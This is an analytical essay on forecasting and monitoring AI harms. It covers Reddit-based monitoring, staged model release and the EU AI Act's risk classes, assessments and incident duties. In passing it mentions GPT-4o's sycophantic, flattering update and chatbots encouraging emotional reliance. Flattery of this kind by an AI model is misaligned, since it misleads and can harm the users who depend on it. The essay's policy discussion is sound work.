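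The Washington Post had already published an article about AI therapy four days before the date of the alert, and OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its safety documentation for GPT-4o that August. But most early coverage was personal stories, so the Reddit data could have added evidence that the use of AI for therapy was growing.

A use can become more common without causing more harm. About a fifth of the posts about therapy described a positive effect on the writer's life. The alert would have been a good reason for OpenAI to test GPT-4o for sycophancy, but it would not have proved that the model was hurting people.

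Public posts can show how much people care about a particular use of an AI system, which message counts don't measure. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints about the change involved emotional engagement, although only about 2% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for descriptions of AI harms or fears about them. The model selected 575,000 posts, which included reports of privacy breaches by agents and grief over discontinued AI companions. The researchers checked 50 of the selected posts and found that 15 did not belong. They also checked 50 rejected posts and found one that the model should have selected. If that rate held across the roughly five million rejected posts, the model would have missed about 100,000.

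Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public. If a chatbot tells a nursing home resident to take the wrong dose of a medicine, the resident is unlikely to post about it. A provider can use a rise in posts to decide where to look for problems, but a lack of posts is poor evidence that a system is harmless.

### Harms that cannot wait for monitoring

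Learning from experience works only if the first harms are small enough to bear. If a model helps someone create a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model won't stop the virus from spreading. Van de Poel asks for compensation when harm is irreversible, but that would be little help in a pandemic. To prevent such harms, the provider has to rely on tests and restrictions before release, despite their gaps. Anthropic took this approach with biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 initially passed most requests, including many harmless ones, to the weaker model.

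Limiting access to a model does not always work. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed where to find the model online. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, but a first release stage that relies on limited access may be less safe than the provider thinks.

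*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, notes that an experiment is something people can stop, adjust or leave. A provider can no longer stop or adjust the experiment once it publishes a model's weights, but it can run the model on its own servers before publishing them. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion this way in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

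Slow harms are also hard to detect before full release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that serious research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Anthropic's partners found thousands of software flaws in nine weeks, but that was too short a time to learn whether programmers lose skills when a model does their work. A provider could wait longer, but Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that happened, a long delay by one company would protect people for only part of the delay.

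Monitoring may never detect harms that are spread thinly across many people. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software usually doesn't know why, so she has nothing to report. A provider could look for such harms by releasing the system in some regions before others and comparing the regions. The comparison ends once everyone has access, and it fails sooner if people in the regions still waiting use a rival's product.

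### Consent

Patients in a medical trial normally agree to take part. Martin and Schinzinger, in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, wanted a similar rule for new technologies, but van de Poel thinks individual consent would not work. Nobody can identify everyone whom a technology will affect, and if everyone had to agree, one person could block something that would greatly benefit the rest. The provider also can't tell people about risks it doesn't know about. Van de Poel therefore calls for approval by a democratically legitimate body, and a right to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it.

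People can usually stop using a chatbot they dislike, but employees may have to use whatever software their manager chooses. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to employees. For them, approval and a say in the rules matter more than a right to opt out.

OpenAI decided for itself when to publish each version of GPT-2. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with the US government from the start. After the suspension, it promised officials earlier access to its most capable models so they can test the safeguards before a broad release. This arrangement is closer to what van de Poel wants, but the promise is voluntary, and American officials answer to only some of the people a worldwide release affects.

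## What European law asks assessors to foresee

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is replacing some of these voluntary promises with legal duties. It is the fullest attempt so far to make companies and public bodies assess an AI system's risks before release and keep checking them afterwards. The Act grew out of the proposal that Heesen and colleagues discussed in 2021, and its risk classes serve much the same purpose as their criticality rating.

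Many of the Act's most important duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. One reason was that the technical standards were late. If a provider follows these standards, the authorities presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

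| Category | Example | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A tool for undressing people in photographs without their consent | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for bans that the omnibus added |
| High-risk because of a listed use | Hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of product safety law | The skin clinic's mole sorter | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | A general chatbot, which must make clear that it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
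| Minimal risk | Pricing software at a petrol station | Almost no duties |
| General-purpose models | The model behind ChatGPT | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### Classification by intended purpose

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under European product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The provider may conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons and register the system.

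Under the Act, the intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents. The provider can therefore classify a system before release, when it has no users to observe. But the intended purpose excludes uses the provider hasn't described. ChatGPT's users moved towards personal advice without OpenAI making it a primary focus, and nothing in the Act would have required OpenAI to reclassify the product in response.

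The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an AI system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough. For example, a chatbot would be high-risk if its terms forbid using it to screen job applicants but the provider's website shows a manager ranking CVs with it.

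The law firm PLMJ objects that this blurs the line between a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The objection is fair, since the Act defines misuse as use *outside* the intended purpose, but separating the two strictly would reward providers for being vague. A bigger weakness is that a provider can avoid the high-risk class by clearly excluding the listed uses in all its materials, which changes the documents more than it changes how people use the system. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

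A company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can take on the legal duties of a provider. The omnibus requires the original provider to help by sharing documents, disclosing known failures and giving technical access, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A company that builds the tool despite such an exclusion may therefore have to assess the risk without this help, and so with less information about the model.

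The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, but only within the areas already listed. Companionship falls outside those areas, so adding it would probably need new legislation. Pricing software for petrol stations isn't listed either, and even if it were, a provider assessing only its own product could easily miss the harm.

The transition rules also take little account of changes in use. If a provider first sells a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the requirements start to apply in December, without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) If the number of employers using the system grows from ten to ten thousand, the expected harm may grow a thousandfold, but the exemption continues. The provider might even put off a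 safety improvement because it would count as a significant change and end the exemption.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The provider of a high-risk system needs a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. Article 9 sets out four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
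3. Evaluate other risks that monitoring reveals after release.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks.

Misuse here includes any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, even if it isn't malicious. If the provider of the symptom chatbot intends it only for adults, a parent who asks about a child's medicine is misusing it in this sense. So is someone who follows its advice instead of calling a doctor when the instructions say to call one. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds risks from the interaction between a system and its environment.

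Article 9 therefore covers much more than technical faults, including two of Grunwald's obstacles, unplanned uses and users' behaviour. It can't do much about ignorance, because providers only have to consider harms they could reasonably foresee.

The word "reasonably" also means that a provider cannot avoid its duties by not looking for risks. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that providers must anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. As software for listing possible harms gets cheaper, providers should find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen a harm the software would have listed in minutes.

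Foreseeing a misuse is much easier than estimating how common it will be. Suppose the provider of the symptom chatbot correctly foresees that parents will ask about medicine doses, but expects 500 to ask when 50,000 will. At the rates in the earlier example, it would expect 30 harms a year when the true number is 3,000. The provider judges whether the risk that remains after its safety measures is acceptable. It might well accept 30 harms and reject 3,000, so underestimating the number of parents could change its decision even though it foresaw the misuse.

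Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The omnibus weakened Article 4, which concerns staff training. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether reliance grows over the years, as it may have done among the Polish doctors who used AI in colonoscopies.

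Article 9 mostly leaves out market-wide effects, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. A provider of hiring software can lower the software's error rate, but design changes can't do much about the effects of every employer in a trade buying the same product. It seems fair not to hold the provider responsible for the whole market, but the Act doesn't make anyone else responsible for it.

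Very large online platforms are a partial exception. They must assess risks to society under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, and the omnibus makes those assessments the starting point for examining AI systems built into the platforms. The assessments cover effects on a much larger scale than most product assessments do, but each one is still limited to a single company.

### The ban on sexualised images without consent

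The omnibus also uses foreseeability to decide what is illegal. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to create such material, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes.

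Under this test, the regulator only has to show that ordinary users could foreseeably make the images and that the safeguards were inadequate. It doesn't have to estimate how many images people will make. The test suits harms that are easy to recognise, with no legitimate benefit to weigh against them. It would work badly for relationship advice, where the same answer can help one person and hurt another.

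The ban took effect almost a year after Grok's image editor flooded X with sexualised images, and it covers only some of those images. It applies to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini would usually not be covered, though other laws may still protect her.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Providers can't know every place where their systems will be used, so Article 27 requires some deployers to do their own assessments. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must assess how most high-risk systems whose uses the law lists could affect people's fundamental rights. So must companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses hiring software doesn't have to do this assessment.

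The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it could affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. A deployer can often answer these questions much better than the provider. A welfare office that handles 20,000 claims a year knows roughly how many people its software will affect, while the provider may not know which offices will buy it.

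Masai and colleagues criticise the assessment for concentrating on intended uses, although technologies often have unintended effects. The criticism is largely right but slightly too strong, because Article 27 requires deployers to take account of the information they get from the provider, which has to include known or foreseeable circumstances in which misuse could create risks. A careful deployer would therefore see some misuse, but only misuse that the provider had foreseen. Nobody has to look for effects beyond the deployer's own use of the system.

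The European Parliament had proposed that deployers involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, including equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, employers' organisations and trade unions. Masai and colleagues found that the final article omits this consultation. Deployers may still consult people voluntarily, but those under pressure to save time or money have a reason not to. Officials at a welfare office might not realise that its chatbot misunderstands claimants who speak a colloquial variety of the language, which a short meeting with claimants could reveal.

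Timing is another problem, because the provider has usually finished the product by the time a deployer does the assessment. Masai and colleagues point out that deployers typically have little ability to change the product's design. The welfare office can add a telephone line or decide not to buy the chatbot, but it probably can't retrain the model. If many offices refused to buy it for the same reason, the provider would have a strong incentive to fix it, but no rule requires the offices to coordinate.

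Deployers have to update the assessment when something in it changes, but Masai and colleagues note that Article 27 contains no criteria for judging such changes. If an office processes 20,000 claims in the first year and 22,000 in the second, a new assessment would probably be a waste of time. But if staff stop checking the software's recommendations, the harm could rise sharply even if the number of claims and the software stayed the same. The office would notice only if someone was measuring how often staff overruled the software.

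Rights and risk assessment are also in tension, because a court normally decides whether someone violated a right, while a risk assessor estimates how likely and severe a harm would be. Masai and colleagues worry that people will come to regard violations of rights as acceptable once a deployer has "managed" the risk. The worry is reasonable, but before a system is in use there is no violation to judge, so assessors have to estimate likelihood to some extent. The deployer can still decide that certain harms, such as excluding an ethnic group from benefits, are unacceptable whenever it could realistically make them less likely.

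The EU's AI Office has to develop a questionnaire to make the work easier for deployers. Some scholars fear that this will turn the assessment into box-ticking. The omnibus also allows deployers to reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. That saves duplicate work, but a form written for privacy risks is unlikely to cover how staff will react to a wrong recommendation.

### Monitoring and incident reports

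Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. This is the Act's equivalent of the post-market monitoring used for medicines. Grunwald points out that data from the future does not exist, and the Act addresses this mainly by requiring providers to feed monitoring results into their risk management process and revise their estimates as data become available.

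The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to listed uses. The European Union says the change lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. A mole sorter and a hiring system need different monitoring, but if every provider records problems differently, regulators will find it harder to compare products or notice an error that several of them share.

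Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and some other cases.

The duty to report depends on the provider finding a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. A biopsy can reveal that link when the mole sorter misses a patient's cancer, but the link is harder to find when harm spreads through other people's decisions. If a chatbot's advice sends thousands of people with coughs to emergency departments, and a heart patient dies in a crowded one, nobody is likely to connect the death with the chatbot, even if indirectly caused incidents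 count.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Intended purpose is a poor basis for regulating a model that can do thousands of things, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider can know this number before release, though it is a crude measure. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, including how many businesses and individuals use it.

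Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties apply without anyone first declaring a high-risk purpose, so they cover some of the surprises that classification by use would miss.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its safety chapter requires providers to examine four risks in every case: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, and update their risk reports if a model's use changes so much that their reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. ChatGPT's move towards personal advice would have called for a similar reassessment. But emotional dependence and loss of skills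 are not among the four named risks, so a provider has more room to decide that they aren't systemic.

The code also requires providers to assign people within the company to oversee risks, own them, provide support and monitoring, and independently check the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this measure needs the most clarification. The measure could matter a good deal in practice, because a person with responsibility for the risk and authority to delay the release might have given more weight to the testers who had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update.

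Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that the provider has complied with the law. Only harmonised standards can do that, and the European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission nevertheless questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

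### Dabrock's objection

In a 2021 interview printed in the white paper by Heesen and colleagues, Peter Dabrock argued that this kind of law faces a basic difficulty if a system's criticality depends on both what the system learns and where people use it. Regulators could try to keep up with every change, but he thought this would take an extremely dense set of rules and hold back innovation. Or they could rely mainly on liability and consumer protection after release, but he doubted that a criticality rating would then contribute much beyond a first check of whether a system is technically robust and suitable for its field.

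Heesen and colleagues answer, in the same paper, that classification before use is necessary but not sufficient. If the law relied only on remedies afterwards, people harmed by an AI system would have to pursue their own cases, often without the knowledge or money to do so. But Heesen and colleagues agree that classification needs support from monitoring and from quick, effective and easy-to-use complaint procedures, especially when systems act very independently or could do irreversible harm. They want lawmakers to set up these procedures in advance. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how effective classification can be.

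The Act's history gives Dabrock some support. The rules were so dense that the standards bodies could not finish their work on time, and providers now also have guidelines, codes and templates to follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus mainly bought time. Yet the rules don't follow every change of context, as the exemption for older systems shows. The Act therefore has some of the drawbacks of Dabrock's first option without the close tracking that was supposed to justify them.

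His second option has had little more success. The EU extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, so the parents of a child harmed by a wrong dose may be able to claim compensation. But those rules don't cover discrimination as such, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The AI Act lets people complain to the authorities and, for many decisions made with high-risk systems, demand an explanation from the deployer. These rights are closer to what Heesen and colleagues wanted, and should help a job applicant who would otherwise not know why she keeps being turned down.

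Liability and complaints work only if someone notices the harm and thinks it is worth pursuing. A German driver who pays slightly too much for petrol because of pricing software has little reason to sue. Since the Act doesn't class that software as high-risk, only a competition authority is likely to investigate it.
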